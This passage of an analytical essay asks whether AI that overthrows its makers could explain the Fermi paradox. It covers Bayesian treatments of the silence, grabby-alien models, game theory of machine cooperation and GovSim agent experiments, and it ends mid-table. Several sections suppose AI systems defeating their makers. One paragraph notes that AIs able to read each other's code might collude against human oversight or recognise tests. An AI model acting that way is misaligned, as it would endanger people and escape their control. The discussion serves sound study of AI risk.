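Ivliev doesn't think quietness solves the puzzle, though. Over millions of years, even one old machine society within range should have left probes in or near our solar system, and nobody has found any. He considers whether such societies might expand very thinly, stay below our detection limits, or all follow a rule against sending probes. He prefers the explanation that no civilisation near enough to reach us ever built a self-running industry in space. The difficulty would then lie before that stage, and AI is only one possible cause.

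Ivliev may give too much weight to the fact that no probes have been found. The Moon alone has about 38 million square kilometres of surface, and a dormant 10-kilogram object could lie almost anywhere on it, or on any of a vast number of asteroids. He describes searches for alien artefacts as underdeveloped. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested looking through images from lunar spacecraft, which would be a start. Until somebody has searched thoroughly, the evidence against quiet machines will remain much weaker than the evidence against loud ones.

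Quietness would still have to be very common among machine societies to explain the silence, since we would probably notice a single loud one in the Milky Way. Ivliev gives reasons why a cautious society would use little energy, but a machine that maximises paperclips or prime numbers would ignore those reasons.

### Hidden machines that destroy newcomers

The Berserker hypothesis, which Bailey also considered, needs only a single machine society. It takes its name from Fred Saberhagen's science fiction about war machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* describes a version in which the first lasting civilisation in the galaxy wanted to preserve it, so it buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet. The outposts destroy any newcomer that becomes able and willing to consume the galaxy. Another comment suggests a milder arrangement,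 in which an older society's machines let species reach humanity's level but prevent them from colonising galaxies.

A simple game in the same discussion shows why machines might hide. One hundred players are in separate rooms, and one is the strongest, but nobody knows which. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing. If all the other players hide, a player who also hides is certain to get the small prize, while one who expands has a 1% chance of the large one. On average, expanding is then better only if the large prize is worth more than 100 small ones.

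A machine that is almost content with one star would therefore hide. But one that values stars in proportion to their number would risk expanding, because the galaxy is worth 100 billion times as much to it as its own star. Caution by the strongest machine alone would still explain the silence, as long as it hid and destroyed any others that expanded.

That society would have to be extremely reliable, since missing one newcomer in a few billion years could be enough to fill the galaxy with visible machines. It must also have spread widely without being seen. Humanity's survival needs explaining too, since oxygen has made Earth's atmosphere unusual for more than two billion years and our radio signals have been leaking into space for about a century. The hidden machines must either not have noticed these signs or be waiting until humans can travel between stars.

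If they exist, newcomers die because of somebody else's AI, whereas the silence claim blames the AI that each civilisation built itself.

### Machines that destroy themselves as well

If conflict destroys the machines as well as their makers, it can explain why we see no sign of either, without assuming that surviving machines spread too fast for us to see them coming, stay small or hide well.

Timing gives this reply some support. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from a space industry that could extend itself without help, while Garrett cites forecasts that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades. If both guesses are roughly right, victorious machines might spend a century or more confined to one planet and its surroundings, although a superintelligence could shorten that period by improving the technology itself. A war during those years could destroy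 everything. Once the machines had working colonies around other stars, a war would have to reach those colonies too. Garrett wanted biological civilisations to settle several planets for the same reason.

War between the machines could start soon after their makers' defeat. Machines that had cooperated against their makers would no longer have a common enemy, and each might fear that another was about to become too strong to resist. This is the commitment problem again, with machines on both sides. They would also still have the weapons they had used against their makers.

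None of this makes the destruction of machine societies certain. Like a preference for staying at home, destruction would have to be nearly universal to explain why we see none, because any machine society that survived would have millions or billions of years to spread.

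## What the silence says about the odds

Machines that spread visibly would probably have ended the silence by now, so the silence counts against them. That doesn't make it evidence that machines usually perish with their makers, because other hypotheses predict an empty sky just as well. Bayes' rule gives a way to compare them:

$$P(H \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{silence})}$$

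Here *P*(*H*) is the prior, or how probable a hypothesis seemed before anyone looked at the sky. The posterior, its probability after looking, is the prior times the chance of silence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of silence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are common and their machines spread visibly | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.4% |
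| Civilisations are common, but they and their machines perish without trace | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Civilisations are rare | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 85% |

The priors are only illustrative. With these numbers, the silence almost eliminates the first hypothesis and raises the probability of the second, destruction, from 10% to 14%. The probability of the third, rarity, rises in the same proportion, so rarity remains six times as probable as destruction, and the silence doesn't help to decide between them. Someone who had started with 60% for destruction and 10% for rarity would end with 85% for destruction.

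The result also depends on the figure of 0.01, which should be 0.5 if astronomers have searched so little that they would have missed even visible machines half the time. The posteriors are then about 18%, 12% and 71%, so the silence hardly raises the probability of the second hypothesis.

If civilisations are rare, the sky would look empty whether or not AI destroyed the few that arose, so their rarity is not evidence that AI is safer. Someone who thought AI had a 30% chance of destroying its makers should still think so after concluding that humanity is alone.

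### Why an empty galaxy may not be surprising

The comparison depends heavily on how likely it was to begin with that civilisations are rare. Sandberg and colleagues argue that astronomers have underestimated this probability by using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the mistake of relying on single best guesses with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because several factors are sometimes low together. Multiplying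 the best guesses leaves out this possibility.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the Drake equation itself, first drawing each factor from previously published estimates. The average was 53 million civilisations, but 30% of the draws gave an expected number below one, which they treat as humanity being alone in the galaxy. In 10% of the draws, humanity was alone in the observable universe.

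For a second calculation, they used their own judgement of what scientists know. They gave most factors a range of one to three powers of ten, and *L* a range of 100 to 10 billion years. They gave the origin of life a far wider spread, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how often chemistry produces something that can evolve. The chance that we are alone rose to 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

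Only after this did they apply Bayes' rule to several kinds of silence.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median *L*, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 |
| None within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide civilisation in a survey of other galaxies | 66% | 54% | 900,000 |
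| No settlers have ever reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 1,000,000 |

The last column is the most relevant to AI. Whichever evidence Sandberg and colleagues used, their estimate of how long civilisations last fell by little more than half, while the median chance of life starting on a suitable planet fell from 0.64 to as low as 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Surprising evidence changes the least certain beliefs most, which here are those about the origin of life. The researchers conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out.

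The last row needs some care because the settlement model in the paper's main text doesn't include the chance that a civilisation destroys itself before it spreads. Civilisations in the model simply appear at a certain rate and then spread, so it provides little evidence about whether AI stops them.

The estimated chance that we are alone also depends mostly on the wide range of values given to the origin of life. A probability can't be higher than 1 but can be as close to zero as one likes, so extra uncertainty mostly adds very low values. One critic notes that if chemists thought of another way life might start, this could widen the uncertainty and make life seem rarer, although another route should make it more likely. When the critic reran the model with a chance of life between 1% and 100% on each suitable planet, and with some other values changed, the chance that we are alone fell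 to about 6% for the galaxy and almost nothing for the observable universe.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, also narrowed the range, arguing that nobody can test a theory in which life is so rare that it needs a universe vastly larger than the observable one. In his main calculation, the galaxy is empty 36% of the time, but the observable universe is empty only 0.13% of the time. The case for a possibly empty galaxy is therefore stronger than the case for an empty universe. That is enough for Sandberg and colleagues' main point about the Milky Way, which requires only that very low values be plausible.

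### Skies that nobody is there to see

"The chance of silence" is ambiguous if machines prevent new civilisations from arising. Imagine 100 planets that could each have produced a civilisation like ours. Machines take over 90 of them before one arises. Of the ten civilisations that do arise, one sees the machines coming and nine see nothing.

On 9% of the planets there is both a silent sky and a civilisation to observe it, but 90% of the civilisations that look find silence. Putting 0.09 into the first row of the opening table gives visible machines a posterior of about 4%, while 0.9 gives them 28%. The right number depends on whether our existence is part of the evidence or just a condition for asking the question.

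Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) build a model on this effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the regions it controls, lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it, and keeps civilisations like ours from appearing there. They call all other civilisations "quiet".

Their starting point is that humanity seems to have arrived early. Suppose that advanced life requires *n* hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to

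$$T^{\,n}$$

If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets don't stay habitable for very long.

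Grabby civilisations would explain why we are here now, because they will eventually fill the universe and any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before they arrived. The model has three unknowns. Earth's history suggests how many hard steps there were, the date of our own appearance suggests how often grabby civilisations appear, and the empty sky suggests how fast they expand. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see some of their regions. Since we don't, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. They also estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

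The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can have been. Suppose one in *R* civilisations becomes grabby. With the middle estimate of six hard steps, *R* must exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way. If quiet civilisations last a million years, *R* must exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active there now. If they last 150 years, as in Garrett's scenario, that threshold rises to nearly 70 billion.

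Suppose AI destroyed 99% of civilisations without trace and the rest became grabby. *R* would be 100, and the expected number of other civilisations in the Milky Way's history would be about 0.01. AI would be extremely dangerous, but our galaxy would be quiet mainly because no other civilisation had arisen in it.

A small *R* isn't reassuring about AI either. Machines that killed their makers and then expanded would count as a grabby civilisation, so *R* could still be 1 even if AI killed its makers everywhere.

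The model has weak points. The puzzle of our early arrival mostly disappears if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, as some astronomers think. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's, and that ocean worlds would avoid many of the supposed problems. They also assume we would notice a grabby region if we saw one. If the differences are subtle, we can't infer how fast grabby civilisations expand from the apparently empty sky, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders instead.

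### Reasoning from our own existence

In the example of the 100 planets, our existence could count as evidence against machines that prevent observers. If so, it should also count against life being rare, since a universe where life hardly ever starts has few observers too. Including this evidence can reverse the result of the opening table.

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), which weights each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. Few civilisations reach our stage if the Great Filter comes early, whereas many do if it comes late, though most of them stop soon afterwards. Our being at this stage is therefore evidence that the filter is ahead.

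To see how strong the effect is, suppose that the Milky Way produces 1,000 civilisations at our stage if they are common and one if they are rare. Multiplying the products in the opening table by these numbers gives 3, 100 and 0.6, so the posteriors become about 3% for visible machines, 97% for destruction without trace and 0.6% for rarity. With the same observations of the sky, destruction has gone from one-sixth as probable as rarity to about 167 times as probable.

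The rival rule is the self-sampling assumption. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that this rule favours worlds where a higher proportion of people are in your position, regardless of how many there are. If you are wearing a silly hat, you should favour a world where most people wear one, even if its population is small. If we compare ourselves only with civilisations at our own stage, all of them are in our position under both rarity and destruction, so rarity stays six times as probable as destruction.

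The result changes if the comparison includes people who live later. A civilisation that filled the galaxy might have trillions of times as many people as have lived so far, and it would be strange to find ourselves among the very first. The rule then favours futures in which that population never exists. This is the doomsday argument, and it applies to humanity whether or not other civilisations exist.

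Grace later compared these two rules with a third in a longer work. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), at most one of the three rules is correct, but all three imply a greater risk of extinction than people would otherwise expect, except in some cases where the self-sampling assumption gives different results.

Even if SIA is right, it gives no special support to AI as the cause. It favours worlds with many civilisations at our stage, and the silence then rules out those where machines spread visibly. The remaining possibilities include wars that destroy both sides, machines that do not spread, disasters such as a fatal physics experiment that leave nothing behind to expand, and civilisations that survive but remain quiet. SIA favours quiet survival over rarity as strongly as it favours destruction over rarity, because it depends only on the number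 of civilisations at our stage and not on what happens to them next. An AI that kills its makers and spreads is among the late dangers that Grace's argument supports least.

*SIA won't doom you* raises a further objection, that any argument about the filter depends on time, since we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If many civilisations reached our stage at about the same time, there would be plenty of observers and a silent sky only because nobody had yet had time to spread. *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) describes a possible cause. Gamma-ray bursts, which can sterilise planets over thousands of light-years, were about five times as frequent near Earth when it formed as they are now. As they became rarer, life across the galaxy may have had its first long stretch without interruption. It is still unknown whether the decline was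 large enough.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises the other objection. If advanced machines could run vast numbers of simulations of people like us, SIA would strongly favour worlds where they do, and in those worlds some civilisation or its AI got past the filter. We would then probably be in a simulation, and the sky we see might tell us little about real galaxies. Some people take this as a reason to reject SIA, and others take it as a reason to ignore SIA's conclusion about the filter.

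### A calculation in which AI nearly always wins

De Visscher's study seems to offer a more direct estimate of how often machines prevail. He ran two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for artificial ones, hundreds of thousands of times. He assumed that developing an AI able to communicate between stars is a second filter, as hard to pass as the first, developing interstellar communication. In his main calculation, the median lifetime is 1,000 years for biological civilisations and a million for AI.

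| Region | Empty | AI dominates | Biology dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 36.1% | 48.2% | 15.7% |
| Observable universe | 0.13% | 99.52% | 0.35% |

De Visscher's conclusion that AI prevails, which he calls very robust, follows from how he scored each run. He counted a region as dominated by AI whenever the expected number of AIs there passed the threshold for presence, no matter how many biological civilisations were there.

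The result depends heavily on this rule. In at least 99% of his runs, the observable universe also contains biological civilisations. If the rule were reversed, so that biology counted as dominant wherever it was present, biology would dominate at least 99% of universes instead of 0.35%.

In another version he gave both kinds the same range of lifetimes, which made biological civilisations about 100 times as numerous as AIs. AI still dominated the galaxy in 48% of runs. The median number of biological civilisations was 68, so at least half the runs had some. Under the reversed rule, biology would lead in at least 50% of runs and AI in at most about 27%.

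De Visscher defends his rule by arguing that AI would spread much faster than its makers. This assumption may well be true, but the simulation doesn't test it. His account also doesn't involve conflict, since he expects AIs to ignore biological civilisations and to merge with one another when they meet. He explains the silence by the AIs' efficiency and lack of interest in us, so his study doesn't support the majority claim even if AI does dominate the universe.

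### When the filter comes

The Great Filter may not be a single disaster or even a barrier. Wilman and colleagues show this with rough arithmetic based on Hanson's original scheme. Suppose that each of nine biological steps would typically take 30 billion years but took only 0.3 billion on Earth, giving each about a 1% chance of happening that quickly. Add a 1% chance of a suitable star and planet, and a 1% chance that a civilisation avoids destroying itself. Together these give

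$$0.01^{11} = 10^{-22}$$

The observable universe has about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If each had about a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of producing an expanding civilisation, we would expect one. Most planets would run out of time before producing one, but nothing else would block them.

In this example, 99% of civilisations destroy themselves. Even if none did, there would be only about 100 expanding civilisations in the observable universe, far too few for us to expect one in our galaxy.

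Nobody has measured any of these chances. Life seems to have started within a few hundred million years of oceans forming, but this is only weak evidence that the step is easy, though some take it as a sign that it is. In the hard-steps model, on planets where every step succeeds in time, the hard steps all take about equally long on average, however difficult each one was. The origin of complex cells is the most popular candidate for an early filter, because all plants, animals and fungi descend from one common ancestor and the oldest known fossils of such cells date from about 600 million years after the rise of oxygen. Some biologists dispute that this origin was so special.

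Telescopes could help decide between an early and a late filter. Finding many planets with life and none with technology would point to a late one. If astronomers found technology about as often as life, the filter would probably be behind us. Finding neither would settle much less, since life may be rare, too far away or hard to detect.

Wilman and colleagues accept that AI could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but consider Garrett's conclusion about the silence "less clear-cut". They think it is more speculative whether a superintelligence would also endanger itself. They suggest that signs of machines on a world without signs of life could point to a late filter. Such a discovery would end the silence and so refute the silence claim. It might still support the majority claim if astronomers could somehow tell that the makers had died fighting their machines rather than simply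 given way to them.

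## Whether machines could keep order among themselves

Machines that had defeated their makers would have no government above them unless they built one. Thomas Hobbes described the same problem among people in *Leviathan* (1651), arguing that where nobody is strong enough to frighten the rest into obedience, everyone has reason to attack, even if nobody is wicked. Some of his reasons apply to machines better than others, and machines may have ways to avoid such conflict that people lack.

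### Hobbes's causes of quarrel

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger, so strength alone makes nobody safe. People then quarrel for three reasons: they compete for things they cannot all have, they distrust one another and try to overpower others before being overpowered, and they fight for glory, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

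Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days and not a single shower. People build and trade little during such a period because they cannot count on keeping the results.

Machines that wanted ever more energy and hardware would compete for them. Glory seems less likely to matter, although a machine might punish small slights if a fierce reputation kept others away. Distrust is the cause of conflict that requires the fewest assumptions. Hobbes notes that some people pursue conquest further than their safety requires, which forces others who would have been content with less to expand too. In the same way, one ambitious machine could push a hundred unambitious ones into an arms race.

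It is harder to say whether machines would be roughly equal. Two copies of a program on similar computers are more evenly matched than any two people, but a machine that had improved itself far beyond the others might be safe even from all of them together. Hobbes also argues that fear of death inclines people towards peace. A machine with backups in several places risks less by fighting than a person does, though it may also have more to lose if it could otherwise exist for a million years.

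### When cheating doesn't pay

As in Salib and Goldstein's trade model, repeated dealings can make it worthwhile to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Four payoffs describe each round:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a machine gets by cheating one that cooperates.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both cooperate.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat.
- *S* is what a machine gets if it cooperates and the other cheats.

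In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is the largest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*. Suppose that each machine cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let δ be the weight on the future, meaning how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. Steady cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

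$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the weight on the future must be at least 0.5. This weight reflects both patience and the chance of another round. A perfectly patient machine with only a 40% chance of surviving until the next round has a weight of 0.4, so it would cheat.

This assumes that the other machine always notices. If cheating comes to light only with probability *q*, the condition becomes

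$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+q(R-P)}$$

If others detect cheating only one time in five, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.83.

Easy copying and disposable identities have the same effect as poor detection. A machine could make a copy, send it out to cheat, keep the gains and delete it. The victims might detect every theft and still have nobody to punish. If half the cheats caught escape punishment by returning under a new name, the chance of punishment falls from one in five to one in ten, and the threshold rises to about 0.91. If every cheat can escape this way, the threat of losing cooperation will not deter them.

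Distrusting newcomers would help. Suppose that the others refuse to cooperate with any new identity for a fixed number of rounds, and that the weight on the future is 0.9. A probation of two rounds is long enough to make cheating unprofitable if they detect every cheat, but it must last eight rounds if they detect only one in five. Honest newcomers would also have to serve this probation, and a society that made thousands of copies a day might have most of its members on probation. It could instead hold each machine responsible for all its copies, if the others could trace who had made them.

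### Reading each other's code

Machines may be able to inspect one another's programs, which could let them cooperate even if they never expect to meet again. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects (cheats). If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other player's program defects, so neither gains by switching.

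Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. He also proves that programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to minimise its payoff. In the example, that minimum is 1. If *S* is 0, one machine could always cooperate while the other cooperated only half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. This unfair arrangement can be an equilibrium, and so can mutual defection. Readable code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The proof covers only one player switching programs alone, so several machines might still gain by switching together.

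The method is fragile because it compares the programs' text, so one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs count as different. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and instead study programs that run each other, so that two programs that behave alike are treated alike.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use proofs to study software and human institutions that can read each other's rules. Their program DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate if the search is long enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. Each copy can prove that a short enough proof of cooperation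 would lead to cooperation, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns this into a proof that they do cooperate.

Small differences in design can produce surprising results. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. DupocBot does the reverse, defecting unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that DupocBot always exploits CupodBot, at least in the proof system it uses. Because the programs are mirror images, they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

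Duclaux and colleagues also consider machines that see only part of each other's programs. If both can always change what they do without changing what the other sees, reading code adds nothing, and the prisoner's dilemma again ends in mutual defection. Testing has the same weakness if a machine can recognise a test. In the researchers' experiments, greater transparency allowed more cooperation. The researchers worry that AI systems that can read one another might also collude against human oversight. This ability could therefore help machines win a war with their makers as well as keep order among themselves afterwards.

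A machine could also show others one program and run another. To make its promise believable, it might run on hardware that the others had inspected and that it could not alter. That could solve the commitment problem, but only if the machine still could not alter the hardware after becoming much stronger than those who had inspected it.

### Shared goals, merged goals and a singleton

Copies of a machine don't need to bargain if they have the same goal, but identical programs don't guarantee this, because a goal can refer to the machine that holds it. If two copies both aim for as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, they have no reason to fight over a factory. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, they are rivals from the start.

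Machines with different goals might agree to merge. Suppose one's goal is paperclips and the other's is prime numbers, and each can expect to get 40% of their combined resources from a war, as in Salib and Goldstein's example. Instead of fighting, they could build a successor that spends half of everything on each goal, then shut themselves down. Neither could later break the bargain, because neither would still exist. But first, each would have to check the successor's program and make sure the other had no hidden copies of itself.

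A singleton, a single power that controls the world, would solve the problem because it would have no rivals. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, an essay on how humans and AI might cooperate, warns that the route to a singleton is dangerous. Anyone who expects another to take over the world soon has reason to attack first, even if the takeover could never have succeeded.

The essay favours having many AIs that keep one another in check, as the branches of government are meant to under the US Constitution. A participant that is small relative to the whole group benefits from rules that let it use everyone else's work. One strong enough to seize everything has much less reason to uphold those rules, so the arrangement depends on no participant becoming that strong.

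### What could break the order

Machines can check a copied file for errors almost perfectly, but copies that learn will still diverge, because experience and later updates change what each one knows and perhaps its goals. Foresight Institute suggests that specialisation could speed this up, because a machine may come to value for its own sake something it first pursued as a means. Under Tennenholtz's rule, two copies would stop treating each other as allies after a single update to one of them.

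A small rate of drift can still cause trouble in a large society. If each of 10,000 machines has a one-in-a-million chance every year of turning hostile, one will do so about once a century, which adds up to about 10,000 hostile machines over a million years. A lasting order would need ways to contain them, because it could not prevent every case.

Fast shifts of power create the same commitment problem among machines as between machines and their makers. Any machine that could improve itself might give its neighbours a reason to attack before it became stronger, and there could be thousands of such machines.

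Weapons that favour the attacker make bargaining harder still. Suppose two equally strong machines must divide something worth 1, and each would lose 0.2 by fighting. If the one that strikes first has a 60% chance of winning, striking first is worth 0.4 to either, so both do better with an even split. If the chance is 90%, striking first is worth 0.7, and no division can give both machines that much. Software might be such a weapon, since an attack through a hidden flaw could take over an opponent before the opponent detected it. Backups that an attacker couldn't reach would make a first strike less attractive.

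All copies of a program may also share the same flaw. If 10,000 independently designed machines each had a 1% chance of falling to an attack, about 100 would fall. If all 10,000 were copies, there would be a 99% chance that none fell and a 1% chance that all of them did. Different designs would keep a single attack from destroying the whole society, but the machines might have different goals and so more reasons to fight.

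### Law without a ruler

In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) disagree with Hobbes's claim that there is no law without a common power. In their model, ordinary participants can deter wrongdoing by punishing it together, as long as some institution tells them what counts as wrong. That institution needs no power to enforce its decisions.

The model has one seller and two buyers who deal with one another indefinitely. For example, suppose each buyer pays 100 per sale, honest delivery costs the seller 55, and payoffs in the next period count for 90% as much as payoffs now.

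| Seller's choice | Value over two periods |
|---|---|
| Deliver honestly to both buyers | 171 |
| Cheat one buyer, who alone refuses to buy next time | 185.5 |
| Cheat one buyer, and both refuse to buy next time | 145 |

The victim's boycott deters the seller only if the other buyer joins it. That can fail because the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating, since one may think a late delivery harmless while the other finds it ruinous. A buyer who has suffered no harm also loses a profitable purchase by joining in.

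An institution can remove the disagreement by publicly classifying acts as wrongful or not. Hadfield and Weingast call its system of reasoning a "common logic", and their examples of such institutions include village elders, merchant guilds and the US Supreme Court. The buyer who was not harmed also has a reason to join the boycott. If it stays out, everyone concludes that it no longer supports the system, the threat of a joint boycott disappears, and the seller can cheat either buyer in future. Each buyer must believe that the rules will protect its interests often enough to make taking part worthwhile, so the rules have to be general, stable, public and impersonal.

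In another paper, Hadfield and Weingast criticise most accounts of law for assuming an enforcer or an inborn taste for fairness. Their model needs neither, so it is useful for thinking about machines that may have no sense of fairness. Such a system might also be easier for machines to run, because they could publish the rules as code and test a planned action against them. The idea isn't purely theoretical, since Elinor Ostrom found human communities that police themselves without a central ruler.

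However, the model works only if participants have stable identities and the penalties hurt them. A boycott can deter a seller who wants next year's sales, but it wouldn't deter a machine that could destroy the two buyers and take their property. Hadfield and Weingast show that such an order can last once everyone expects it to, but they don't show how it begins.

The rules also need only protect those whose help is needed to punish violators. Hadfield and Weingast accept that if two members of an elite can deter the seller alone, the rules might ignore a peasant who also buys from the seller. Machines could likewise have an excellent legal order among themselves without protecting their makers, or any machine too weak to be needed for punishment.

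### Whether evolution would favour peaceful machines

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, expects old machine societies to be cooperative and content with little. He treats morality as evolved solutions to problems of cooperation. Among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania, for example, large-game hunters succeeded on average only once in 37 days of hunting during the wet season. A successful hunter gains little from eating the last part of a big animal, but sharing it may save someone who caught nothing and may return the favour later. Those who share therefore survive more often. Vallstrom argues that the same pressure would act on AIs if they reproduce, vary and compete.

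The second part of his argument concerns diminishing returns, which he defines as benefits that grow more slowly than any root of the amount used. The standard example is a logarithm, where each doubling of resources adds the same benefit, so a machine with one star would gain as much from a second as a machine with 50 billion stars would from another 50 billion. Each extra backup also adds less than the one before. If each has an independent 90% chance of surviving, three give a 99.9% chance that at least one does. Machines with diminishing returns might see no reason to fill a galaxy.

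As evidence, Vallstrom cites studies in which human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income. He also points out that homicide rates have fallen and attitudes have become more tolerant as societies have grown richer. In some experiments, people offer a smaller share or lie more readily when more money is at stake. He concludes that people cooperate more when the stakes are small compared with what they already have. That may be true, but control of a planet would be a large stake for any machine that had only one planet.

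His evidence also mixes cooperation within groups with peace between them. Homicide is mostly violence within a society. For war, he acknowledges a study that found no statistically significant decline in deaths per head. World output per person has risen about fifteenfold since the Industrial Revolution began, and the same period includes two world wars. Fighting those wars required millions of people to cooperate in supplying, transporting and obeying one another. If groups of machines fought, the survivors might well be the groups that cooperated best internally, and evolution would then produce machines that were loyal to their own group and very dangerous to everyone else.

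Evolution also needs repeated trials. If a machine society's first serious war destroyed everything, no descendants would be left to evolve ways of avoiding war, and a singleton would have no competitors to select against it. If machines did evolve over a long period, those that wanted more stars would eventually hold more of them, even if rare at first. Vallstrom replies that fast reproduction is often a disadvantage and that human birth rates have fallen as wealth has risen. But even slow growth would be enough to fill a galaxy as old as the Milky Way.

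Vallstrom's conclusion is an alternative to the silence claim. He argues that societies under strong pressure to cooperate will deal with any danger they can foresee and reduce, so nuclear war and pollution should not explain the silence. On his account, old civilisations eventually give way to machines that survive, get along and leave most of the galaxy alone.

### What each outcome would mean for the silence

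| What happens among the machines | What remains | Effect on the silence claim |
|---|---|---|
| They keep order and expand | Machines at many stars | Counts against it |
| They keep order and stay at home | A quiet machine society | Their goals explain much of the silence |
| A singleton takes over | One agency, expanding or not | Depends on what it wants |
| Armed groups hold one another in check | Several societies, perhaps with colonies | Counts against it if any of them expands |
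| They collapse but some survive | Ruins and machines that might rebuild | Supports it only if they never recover and spread |
| They destroy one another completely | Ruins | Supports it |

Even Hobbes thought that groups could lack a common power without being ruined. He described kings as always ready for war with one another, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Yet people inside each kingdom went on working, so they escaped the misery of a war of all against all. Groups of machines could coexist in the same way for a very long time.

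Killing every machine would also be difficult once they had spread out. If a society had 10,000 separate sites and a war destroyed each one with a probability of 99.9%, about ten would survive on average. If each site's fate were independent of the others, the chance that none survived would be about one in 22,000. Total destruction is much more likely if the machines are all in a few places or share a flaw that one attack can exploit.

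A machine society in permanent disorder could survive but go undetected. Machines that had to use all their resources for defence might never build starships, just as Hobbes thought people at war would give up navigation. But rivalry can advance technology. Germany built the first rocket to reach space as a weapon, and a machine losing a war would have an obvious reason to send a copy of itself to another star.

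## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Researchers can test some of these ideas on a small scale by putting groups of AI agents into a simulated world and recording what they do. Each agent is usually a large language model, a system trained to predict text, connected to a program that gives it a description of the situation and carries out the actions in its reply. These groups are the closest thing to a machine society that anyone can observe, but the agents are far weaker than any AI that could defeat its makers, and most of the experiments involve sharing a resource rather than fighting over it.

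### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons. The fish die out if the stock falls below five tons, and a run succeeds if they last 12 months.

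The agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave will grow back to 100. If each took just 12 tons, the lake would hold 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, when they would empty it. In two other versions with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds on a shared pasture or factory owners on a river that they pollute.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version.

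| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 |
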